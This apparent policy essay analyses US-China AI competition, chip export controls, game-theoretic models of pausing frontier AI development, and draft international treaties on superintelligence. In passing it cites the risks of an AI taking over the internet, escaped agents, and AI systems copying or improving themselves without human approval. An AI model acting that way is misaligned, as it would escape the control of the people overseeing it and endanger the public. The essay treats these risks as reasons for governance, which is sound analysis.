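As long as the controls stay, China's answer makes no difference to the gap. Accepting would still have drawbacks, because foreign inspectors would want access to Chinese laboratories and China couldn't speed up later if Huawei's chips improved. A government that cared only about the ranking would therefore refuse. But it would prefer only a speed limit, which leaves it 20 points behind, to only the controls, which leave it 30 behind, so its objection is more to the combination than to pacing.

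The argument leaves out the danger that a badly controlled AI could take over the internet. If that danger is real, China would benefit from a slower race even in second place. The argument also assumes that the controls work as Amodei hopes, although Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind. And it treats Anthropic's wishes as American policy, but two days after the essay, President Trump called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, BNN Bloomberg reports.

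### From a fixed distance to a fixed ceiling

Chinese readers had reason to suspect a freeze even before Amodei's essay, because American chip policy had already moved toward one. For years, American export controls aimed to keep China a couple of generations behind in key technologies, so the chips that China could buy improved as the best American chips did. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that this "sliding scale" was out of date and that the United States now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

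The rules that followed in October 2022 set fixed technical thresholds, which did not rise as Nvidia's chips improved. They blocked sales to China of chips about as powerful as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and of equipment for making advanced chips. In the index example, a sliding scale would keep the follower 20 points behind indefinitely, while a ceiling at 80 would leave it 70 points behind after ten months, when the leader would have reached 150. The gap between real models has not widened in this way, because chips are only one ingredient of AI. But the rule still halts only one side, at a level below what the leader already has.

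Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that fell just under the thresholds, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the rules to cover them. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule that capped chip exports to most of the world and restricted exports of the most advanced closed model weights. Guo said the United States was overstretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls to "maliciously suppress China" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). His complaint about Amodei 20 months later was milder.

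In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. It dropped the January rule in May and allowed H20 sales again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, with a 25% share for the government. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported in January that Amodei had called the plan "crazy" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He was already known in China as an opponent of selling it chips eight months before he proposed that the world slow down together.

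The H200 sales had reached an impasse by May 2026, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. At the end of that month, the U.S. Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from getting Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through their overseas subsidiaries. China's commerce ministry replied that Washington was again using national security as a "pretext", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

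These reversals weaken the idea of a single American plan to freeze China, since a government with such a plan would hardly have approved the H200. They also make it harder to present the controls as a safety measure, because taking a quarter of the revenue doesn't make a dangerous chip safer.

Given this history, some of Amodei's wording was bound to cause trouble. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Guardian, quotes his aim of keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", which is almost Sullivan's phrase from 2022. The article adds that some analysts already see the chip controls as a kind of pacing that the United States has imposed on China alone.

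Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior power. In *MAD problem*, a magazine article on AI diplomacy, he traces this distrust to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers forced on China in the 19th century. Those treaties have left officials wary of any deal that might slow the country's development or keep it in second place. China made much the same complaint about the partial test ban in 1963, a year before its first nuclear test.

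### Chinese support for limits

Some of China's most prominent AI scientists have themselves called for limits. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honor), and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, met Western researchers in Beijing and agreed on a list of "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

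None of these signers stood to gain from an American lead, so their support is useful evidence that Silicon Valley did not invent the danger. Their red line on self-improvement also shows that a trigger's effect can change over time. In 2024 every public model was so far from the line that it favored nobody in particular. Now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, the same line would be an early trigger, and the leading American laboratories would reach it first.

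The Chinese government has moved in the same direction, though more slowly. It has had a register of algorithms since 2022. In September 2026, the week after Amodei's essay, it published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework. The News International reports that the new edition covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, the last of which Amodei gave as a main reason for slowing down. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

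China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Foreign safety institutes can talk to it, but it has no known power to stop a Chinese company from training a model.

The common ground also has limits. Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Chen Yixin's essay names six principal risks, including threats to the country's political regime. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that he worries most about "hostile forces" using AI for propaganda. A government with that fear wants to control AI inside its borders and have good AI of its own, but it doesn't necessarily want less AI. In the translation in Cowhig (2026),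 *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". Gao's remarks in Hong Kong follow the same order of priorities.

### The September summit

Xi Jinping came to Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. The two governments had agreed in May to hold an official dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced. Beijing publicized the agreement first, and CSIS noted soon after the May meeting that Washington had issued no similar statement.

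Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that, according to the White House, the two countries used the September meeting to name their dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and plan for it to meet by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says that they chose to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

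The Trump-Xi summit produced nothing that binds either side to slow down AI development. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". According to Mills, the leaders agreed only to discuss a system for reporting incidents, which is less than the White House announced. Xi said publicly that AI must stay "under human control", while Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

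Both countries could easily accept an incident channel, because a warning about an escaped agent doesn't change who is ahead. The summit is therefore weak evidence of whether China would accept a limit on capability. It does show that Beijing will discuss AI dangers with Washington while rejecting an American company's plan for dealing with them. The United States was at least as much of an obstacle to a slowdown there as China was.

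### Suspicion, bargaining or catching up

China's reaction could come from real suspicion, bargaining, or a wish to catch up before any limits apply, and each explains part of the record.

Real suspicion best explains the timing of China's complaint about frozen advantages. The complaint appeared in Chinese statements well before September 2026, and Chen Yixin made it in a journal written mainly for Chinese officials, where he had little to gain from misleading Americans. It also rests on verifiable facts, since Sullivan did call for the largest possible lead and Amodei did say he wanted to widen it.

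The clearest sign of bargaining came on August 30, a few weeks before the summit, when a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV set conditions for AI talks. The account often signals official thinking. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the United States would first have to prove that its own companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, and that all parties would have to jointly draw the line between real security threats and "mere technological competition". In its September 9 statement, the commerce ministry similarly offered "constructive and professional discussions" while threatening countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies over distillation. Governments talk this way when they expect to negotiate, and China did agree to the dialogue at the summit. The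 conditions are also fairly reasonable, since Amodei himself wants American companies to accept audits.

China's priorities suggest that it wants to catch up before accepting limits. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia told The Guardian that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't risk it after spending years narrowing the gap. China's latest five-year plan makes spreading AI through the economy a main goal. MLex, a regulatory news service, attributes the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to Beijing's growing confidence that it can do without American chips. If China expects to catch up anyway, it would lose by accepting any limit that takes effect before then.

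Still, a government that wanted only to catch up had good reason to welcome Amodei's essay, because the plan's first two steps would slow only American companies. Chinese commentators mostly denounced the whole plan as a trick, which makes more sense if they doubted that those companies would slow down. Guo's narrower reply would let Beijing accept an American slowdown without joining it.

Suspicion therefore seems to best explain what Chinese speakers say, and bargaining seems to best explain when some of them say it. The wish to catch up probably explains why no Chinese official has responded by proposing a capability trigger. Making such a proposal would be the most informative step Beijing could take, because a government that only distrusted American motives could propose a trigger it considered fair, while one that wanted time would keep objecting to every trigger offered.

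### Other countries behind the frontier

China is the follower with the best chance of catching up, but other countries also worry about their place. In June 2026 the European Union launched a "tech sovereignty" program to expand its own data centers and chip production. The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Europe wants to avoid "risky dependencies on single dominant suppliers". Europe fears losing access to American AI, which is only indirectly an objection to slowing it. Still, a common halt would prolong Europe's dependence if it began before Europe had a frontier developer of its own.

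An American rule aimed at China has already treated some US allies better than others. The broad chip export rule of January 2025 exempted 18 close partners and capped exports to most other countries, including EU members such as Poland, whose government protested.

Poorer countries have received more attention from Beijing than from Washington. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Beijing presents its open models as a way for these countries to share in the technology, and a ban on releasing open weights would end that access. But China faces the same accusation it makes against the United States. On September 9 a reporter asked Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, about claims that China was "pulling up the ladder" on other developing countries. She replied that China "never pulls up the ladder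 from any country" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026).

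## Three models of a leader, a follower and a halt

Whether China should accept a slower race that keeps it in second place depends on the danger and the terms. Three papers from 2026 use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out when a leader and a follower would each accept a slowdown. Their most important numbers are assumptions, so the papers show what an agreement depends on better than they predict whether one would last.

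### How long a leader can stop

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a pause between two rival countries could hold, partly to test Plan A, a US-Chinese pause proposed by the AI Futures Project. Gan starts with a leader that stops alone and calculates how long the follower would need to catch up.

The follower advances by a fixed amount *a* each month through its own research. Learning from the leader also closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. Gan calls this learning diffusion. If the gap is *G*, the follower gains *a* + *δG* each month.

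Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it slows down as it gets closer. Adding the constant *a*/*δ* to the gap makes the arithmetic easy, because that sum shrinks exponentially at the rate *δ*. It starts at *G* + *a*/*δ*, and when the follower draws level only *a*/*δ* is left. The sum has then shrunk by a factor of 1 + *u*, where *u* = *δG*/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Taking logarithms gives

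catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*.

The raw lead is the time the follower would need at its starting speed, or *G*/(*a* + *δG*). Dividing catch-up time by the raw lead gives

catch-up time/raw lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

This ratio is close to 1 if the follower does nearly all its own research, and it grows without limit as the follower depends more on the leader. In the earlier index example, a follower 20 points behind and gaining 5 a month needed four months to catch up. If 4 of those 5 points came from diffusion, *δ* would be 0.2 and *u* would be 4, and catching up would take about eight months.

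If followers do depend on the leader this much, Amodei's rule that a slowdown should be "limited by the lead" allows American companies to stop for about twice the length of their lead. But nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion. Gan takes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, which chose both by judgment, and works backward to find that diffusion would have to supply 81% of the follower's early progress. That figure changes considerably with the assumed lead. In the simple formula, a 12-month catch-up time implies 94% diffusion if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

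The leader can lengthen the follower's catch-up time by slowing either the follower's own research or diffusion. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Chip controls mostly slow the follower's own research, and measures against distillation slow diffusion.

### A frozen gap and a shrinking margin

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the leader's security still gets worse because both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. After a two-year pause, a country that cheats can do its own research four times as fast as at the start.

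The follower's catch-up time after a secret restart therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. A leader that wanted a halt to protect its position would keep its visible lead, but after two years it would have lost more than half of its time to respond to cheating.

To find out whether the countries would agree to such a pause, Gan gives each outcome a value. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries divide control if both pause or both race, while a successful cheater takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

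With control split equally, each country values a joint pause at 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. An open race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0, and a successful breakout (a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time) is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only the 1.0 of an open race. A country therefore has no reason to cheat if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32%.

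When catch-up time is short, inspectors have less time to find a violation, so the same chance of catching it requires more inspection. Inspection costs 27 per unit of intensity in the example, and no country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from having a pause instead of a race. The shortest catch-up time at which both conditions hold, which the paper calls the critical window, is

27 × ln[(breakout − race)/(pause − race)]/(pause − race).

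The logarithm measures how tempting it is to cheat. With equal shares it is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, and the critical window is 6.89 months. Catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the inspection needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

### A 60/40 split

Assuming equal shares favors the follower, because a leader with a head start would probably win a larger share of control in an open race. A pause that freezes the ranking would preserve that advantage. The table applies Gan's payoff formulas to a follower with 40% of the control instead of 50%.

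| Follower's value | 50% of control | 40% of control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Both race | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Breakout succeeds | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Gain from agreeing (pause minus race) | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| Temptation to cheat | 0.383 | 0.570 |
| Critical window, in months | 6.89 | 11.15 |

The last figure matches the one that Gan reports for a 60/40 split. The smaller share lowers the value of a pause but not the value of a successful breakout, so the follower gains less by agreeing and more by cheating. Inspectors now need a 43% chance of catching it in time. The effect on how long the agreement can last is large:

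| Month of the pause | Catch-up time, in months | Agreement can hold at 50/50 | Agreement can hold at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | Yes | No |
| 12 | 8.61 | Yes | No |
| 18 | 7.10 | Yes | No |
| 24 | 5.74 | No | No |

At 60/40 the agreement can hold only until month 2.9. The more a halt favors the leader, the less reason the follower has to keep to it, so a leader that wants the halt to last has a selfish reason to offer better terms. By the same formulas, the leader with 60% gains 1.62 from the pause. If it gave the follower about 0.41, a quarter of that gain, for as long as both complied, the critical window would fall back to 6.89 months.

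A bigger lead also takes the follower longer to erase, an advantage this comparison leaves out. Gan doesn't link the split of control to the size of the lead, but the paper's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader gives some idea of the trade-off. If that follower has a quarter of the leader's computing power, an agreement with equal shares can start only if the lead is at least 4.9 months. With a 60/40 split, the lead must be about 10.4 months, which is longer than most current estimates of America's lead over China.

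### How much rests on assumptions

The values of survival and control are chosen, and Gan says no evidence guides them. The cost of inspection is also a choice. With equal shares, halving it keeps the agreement possible until month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start.

The follower in the main example is also weaker than China appears to be. Its own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. Parrack estimated that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one. With square-root returns, the Chinese laboratory's own research would be about 53% as fast as the American one's. Gan reports results for speeds on either side of that figure. At 42%, the follower catches up in 7.6 months and the agreement can hold until month 2.5. At 71%, it catches up in 6 months and the agreement can't start. On these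 assumptions, a US-Chinese pause would need much cheaper inspection than the example allows.

Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the stopped leader. But if the leader restarted on schedule after three years, it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A breakout is worth 3.2 only if the cheater can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

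The game assumes much lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario it comes from, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by restarting a race, so its threat to restart is not credible and inspections do not deter cheating. Greater danger can therefore make a pause harder to enforce, even though it also makes the pause more valuable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous and the threat credible again, but the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

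### A leader that lets itself be caught

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each can develop AI at any speed from zero to one, while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, which is less than one. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the level that safety research has reached, and it would end all future profit for both firms.

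A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the paper's single measure of how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing course alone, and the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, slowing down is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing isn't. In between, both are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

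In the slowdown, the firm that is behind races at full speed until it catches up. If safety research is not too far behind, the leader waits for that research, sometimes after advancing quickly for a short time. Once the two firms are level, both advance only as fast as safety research does. The leader gives up its entire lead, as it does under a separate halt.

The leader accepts this because of what its rival does after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, the leader is at 0.20, exactly the safe level, and the follower is at 0.10. Safety research moves at half the maximum speed. The table gives each firm's future profits as a multiple of its own starting rate of profit. Fudenberg and Koh report the leader's results when the follower races throughout, and the other values are calculated from their parameters.

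| What happens | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Leader slows, follower catches up and keeps racing, leader races again | 0.340 | Not calculated |
| Leader slows, follower catches up, then both slow | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Both slow at once and the lead stays | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The leader most wants to freeze its lead, and the follower most wants to catch up before slowing, but both prefer either kind of slowdown to a race. So a proposal that freezes the ranking can serve the leader and still leave the follower better off than no agreement would, at least when racing is this dangerous. The leader's preference for a freeze doesn't show that it invented the danger.

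The slowdown is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that develops models privately can build a lasting lead before its rival sees them and responds. In the middle range of danger, firms can keep to a slowdown only if the delay before rivals see each other's models is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten this delay, which supports the part of Amodei's program that Anthropic has already accepted.

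The paper doesn't measure its inputs, so its results can't show how many months a leader should wait. In its model, both firms have the same top speed and neither learns from the other, which leaves out chip shortages and distillation. The paper suggests its results might also apply to the United States and China, but a government that valued military superiority would care about more than the profits in this model.

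### When the follower won't stop

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that a ban on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states, while a state that wins after pausing has no such risk.

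In this model, one state eventually wins even if both pause, and the leader is still more likely to win. A "pause" here is therefore closer to careful development than to a halt.

A calculation from the paper's formulas shows why a follower might race while the leader pauses. Suppose the winner takes everything, a safe win is worth 1, and losing control is worth −2. In the paper's units, set the leader's advantage at 0.2 and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence at 0.1. If both states pause, the follower has a 12% chance of winning, so a pause is worth 0.12 to it. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38%, but a win then carries a 15% risk of losing control. Racing is therefore worth 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or 0.21, so the follower races. The leader still does better by pausing, which is worth 0.51 to it, than by racing too, which is worth 0.45.

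Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". With the numbers above, it occurs when the harm from losing control is between 1.35 and 3.56 times the value of a safe win. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause. If the leader's advantage is 0.1 instead of 0.2, Subversion disappears, and the follower is willing to pause with the leader once the ratio reaches 2.79. The two could still get stuck in a race at any ratio below 4.31, because each might expect the other to race.

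In this example, a larger lead makes the follower harder to persuade, because a follower that expects to lose risks little by gambling. The 60/40 calculation supports the same conclusion. The leader could try to make the gamble less attractive by reducing the winner's advantage over the loser, for example by promising to share the benefits of the technology.

The 15% risk is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, but the other inputs are illustrative. The states also choose only once, so neither can punish the other for racing, and both consider disaster equally bad. That last assumption matters for US-Chinese relations because a government that took the danger less seriously would race in cases where a state in the model would pause. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an accompanying essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says the model shows only that a state can have selfish reasons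 to want a pause, not that states will pause.

### What happens to the lead

| Model | The lead if both cooperate | What could stop the follower from cooperating | Main inputs that nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Stays the same | Its share of control is too small, or inspection costs too much | Value of control, cost of inspection, share of progress from diffusion |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Disappears if the leader waits | Racing isn't dangerous enough, or rivals can hide progress | Effect of progress on profits, speed of safety research, danger of racing |
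| Roussel and colleagues | Remains as a better chance of winning | Racing offers a better chance than pausing | Cost of losing control, size of the lead, value of winning |

These models reach different conclusions about whether a slowdown freezes the lead, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about who has to stop. In Gan's model, both countries stop together, as in a common halt. In the slowdown that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the follower may keep going until it catches up, as in a separate halt. A negotiator who wanted to avoid lock-in could therefore ask for the leader to wait while the follower catches up. The follower would still be advancing quickly during that time, which is safe only if the leader has stopped well short of the dangerous level.

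In all the models, the leader has no say in how early the trigger is, and the follower never doubts the leader's motives. The models show that self-interest alone can produce a frozen lead, a surrendered lead or a refusal to stop, depending on the danger and the terms of the halt, but they can't show whether a particular proposal is a trick.

### Fixing terms before power shifts

The leader and follower in these models mostly know their relative positions. In the real dispute, each side also has to guess who will be stronger later, and that guess affects when it wants a deal. Political scientists have analyzed this problem in wars and call it the commitment problem.

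War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always some division that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why states sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that a rising state can't bind itself to keep a bargain after it has grown stronger. However much it offers now, both states know it will demand more later. In Fearon's account, the declining state may then attack while it still can because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

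Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the same mechanism explains several kinds of conflict, including struggles within a country. Each side can use force now to "lock in" an expected share of what is at stake, and does so when power is about to shift by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace.

When states are very patient, the declining state fights if the rise in its rival's chance of winning a war, multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive the fighting, is larger than the share destroyed. For example, if a war would destroy 20% of the prize, the product must be more than 0.2. If the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by 30 percentage points, the product is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the declining state attacks. If the rise is only 20 points, the product is 0.16 and the declining state makes a deal.

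The rising state has the opposite interest. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that these models predict that rising states will keep the peace and let their power grow. It also notes that Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War while weak and rising, so the prediction can fail.

Applied to AI, this reasoning explains why a leader that expects to lose its lead would want to agree terms now, and why a follower that expects to catch up would rather talk later. The leader's nearest equivalent to using force is export controls. The comparison is loose because they are far less destructive than war, but a leader likewise has reason to use them before it loses its lead. Beijing's reluctance to discuss limits before it has caught up fits what the theory predicts of a rising power, and Chinese leaders could be reluctant even if they worry about the danger.

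But it isn't obvious which side is rising. If AI soon speeds up its own development, the leader could pull away, and the follower would be the one in decline. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to this case and argues that there is a significant risk of "pre-emptive war" as one state gets close to superintelligence. A follower that believed this would want an early halt more than the leader would, even if the halt kept it in second place.

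A halt differs from an ordinary promise because it limits the source of power. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) shows that, in a model where both sides have full information, shifts in power never cause war if countries can negotiate over what makes them powerful. Fearon likewise notes that a rising state may limit its own strength to avoid an attack. A follower could accept a frozen ranking for the same reason if it expected sabotage or harsher restrictions otherwise.

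But a halt also depends on promises. A leader might offer to lift chip controls, or to pay compensation like that in the 60/40 example, in return for the follower's restraint. Once the follower has stopped and fallen out of practice, the leader has less reason to keep its promise. Power can also shift while both sides obey the halt because, as Gan points out, the capacity to break out grows with the stock of chips even while the visible gap stays the same.

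The size of each step also matters. Powell examines bargaining between states over something that is itself a source of power, such as high ground near a border. Each concession strengthens the recipient's next demand. The two sides can still avoid war through a series of small concessions if each shifts power only slightly, but bargaining can break down if one concession would shift power suddenly. A capability trigger just below the point where AI can automate its own research might be such a case, since the first party to cross it could gain a great deal at once. A suspicious follower should find it easier to accept limits that tighten gradually, with checks along the way, than a single threshold that decides who leads.

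## Where draft AI treaties put the line

Several researchers have drafted terms for limits of this kind, and the drafts differ most in where they put the line and who can move it later. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They believe that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe, and they want the United States and China to lead a halt that could last decades. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a "conditional" treaty, which would stop a developer only if inspectors found its model too dangerous.

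| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the line is | 10²⁴ FLOP of training | No figure; national AI safety institutes would choose it |
| Who stops on the first day | Everyone training above the line | Nobody |
| Models that already exist | Stay in use, with a cap on further training | No provision |
| What the follower receives | For China, a veto; for all members, access to chips under inspection | No provision |
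| How the halt ends | No date; the United States and China must both agree | No provision |

### A ceiling below existing models

The MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP was already below the frontier when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues count as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much computation to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling. The leading developers in both countries would therefore have to stop on the same day.

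Smaller training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. To make this enforceable, governments would have 120 days to bring every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit ability than computation, but they say nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they chose a low computation limit. They also want to stop before anyone trains an AI that can do much of the work of AI research, because after that, inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. That was a good reason for an early line in 2025, but stopping before that point is harder now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

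The rule on existing models does the most to preserve the ranking. People could keep using every model trained before the agreement, partly because many have open weights that no government can recall. Further training of an old model would count as "post-training", with a limit of 10²³ FLOP per run. Each run above 10²² FLOP would need both countries' approval, so a developer would need their permission to string together several runs just under the limit. In the index example, the leader would stay at 100 and the follower at 80.

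A ceiling on computation alone would not keep followers behind the leader. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. If the leader's best model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a hundred times the ceiling, a follower could match it with a legal training run after about 4.2 years at that rate. The draft treaty prevents this by also restricting research into better training methods. There is a strong safety reason for this restriction, because the same progress would eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers, but it also takes away the follower's main legal way of catching up.

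Distillation might be another way, but under the draft, any training run above 10²² FLOP would have to use techniques from an approved list. The United States and China could each veto changes to the list, so a Chinese company could train on Claude's answers at that scale only if Washington allowed distillation on the list.

The leader would lose something too. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about training speed, Huawei's site at Horinger could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours, and Colossus 2 could do it in about 15 minutes. Both countries would have enough chips for the training the agreement permits, so America's biggest advantage, its chip supply, would matter only for running finished models. Scher and colleagues list as a drawback of their plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would give up the lead it might have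 built with its chips, but not the lead it already has. An American government that expected to pull away would lose by signing, while one that expected China to catch up could gain.

### What China and everyone else would get

China's main gain would be political. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that runs the agreement, and the council could act only if both agreed. China could therefore block any loosening of the ceiling that seemed to favor American companies. It would also have inspectors at American training sites, which it does not have today.

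The draft would presume approval for sales of AI chips between members, though the presumption would not oblige anyone to sell. Sales of machines that make chips would require the council's consent, so the United States could keep China from buying them. The council could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. The article on chip production has no rule for dividing that output among members. If everyone only replaced worn-out chips, the United States would keep its present lead over China in computing power, about seven to one, for as long as the cap lasted.

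Other countries would get much less. They could buy chips and use existing AI if they joined, and would face export controls if they stayed out. But they would have no vote on the council unless the council admitted them, and the two founding members could amend the agreement without them. This is a clearer case of lock-in than any of the draft's terms for China. Scher and colleagues defend global coverage on safety grounds, estimating that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused.

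A halt doesn't require excluding other countries from decisions, however. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training but a council of 15 countries. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected countries. Most decisions need only a majority, so other countries could outvote the United States and China together.

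### Inspections before a halt

Scholefield and colleagues collect proposed compute thresholds for international agreements but don't set one themselves. The proposals range from 10²¹ FLOP, in a treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. The lowest is about 1/3,000 of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and the highest is about three times that compute. Lawmakers have tended to choose higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶. Crossing these legal thresholds brings extra duties, whereas some of the treaty proposals would forbid further development, at least outside a joint international laboratory.

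The threshold also matters less in the conditional treaty than in the MIRI draft, because crossing it brings only inspections. National AI safety institutes would test the model at intervals during training, while accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If an institute was not convinced that the risk was acceptable, the government would have to make sure the developer paused. That pause would depend on the institute's judgment rather than on a fixed trigger.

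The leader's model would probably be the first to alarm inspectors, and its rivals could then catch up while it waited. But the leader could also pull further ahead. Institutes could demand a "safety case", a structured argument that risks stay below stated levels, and a company with more money and safety researchers might pass where a smaller rival failed and had to stop. The treaty doesn't determine which companies would gain, and the result depends heavily on how strict the inspectors are.

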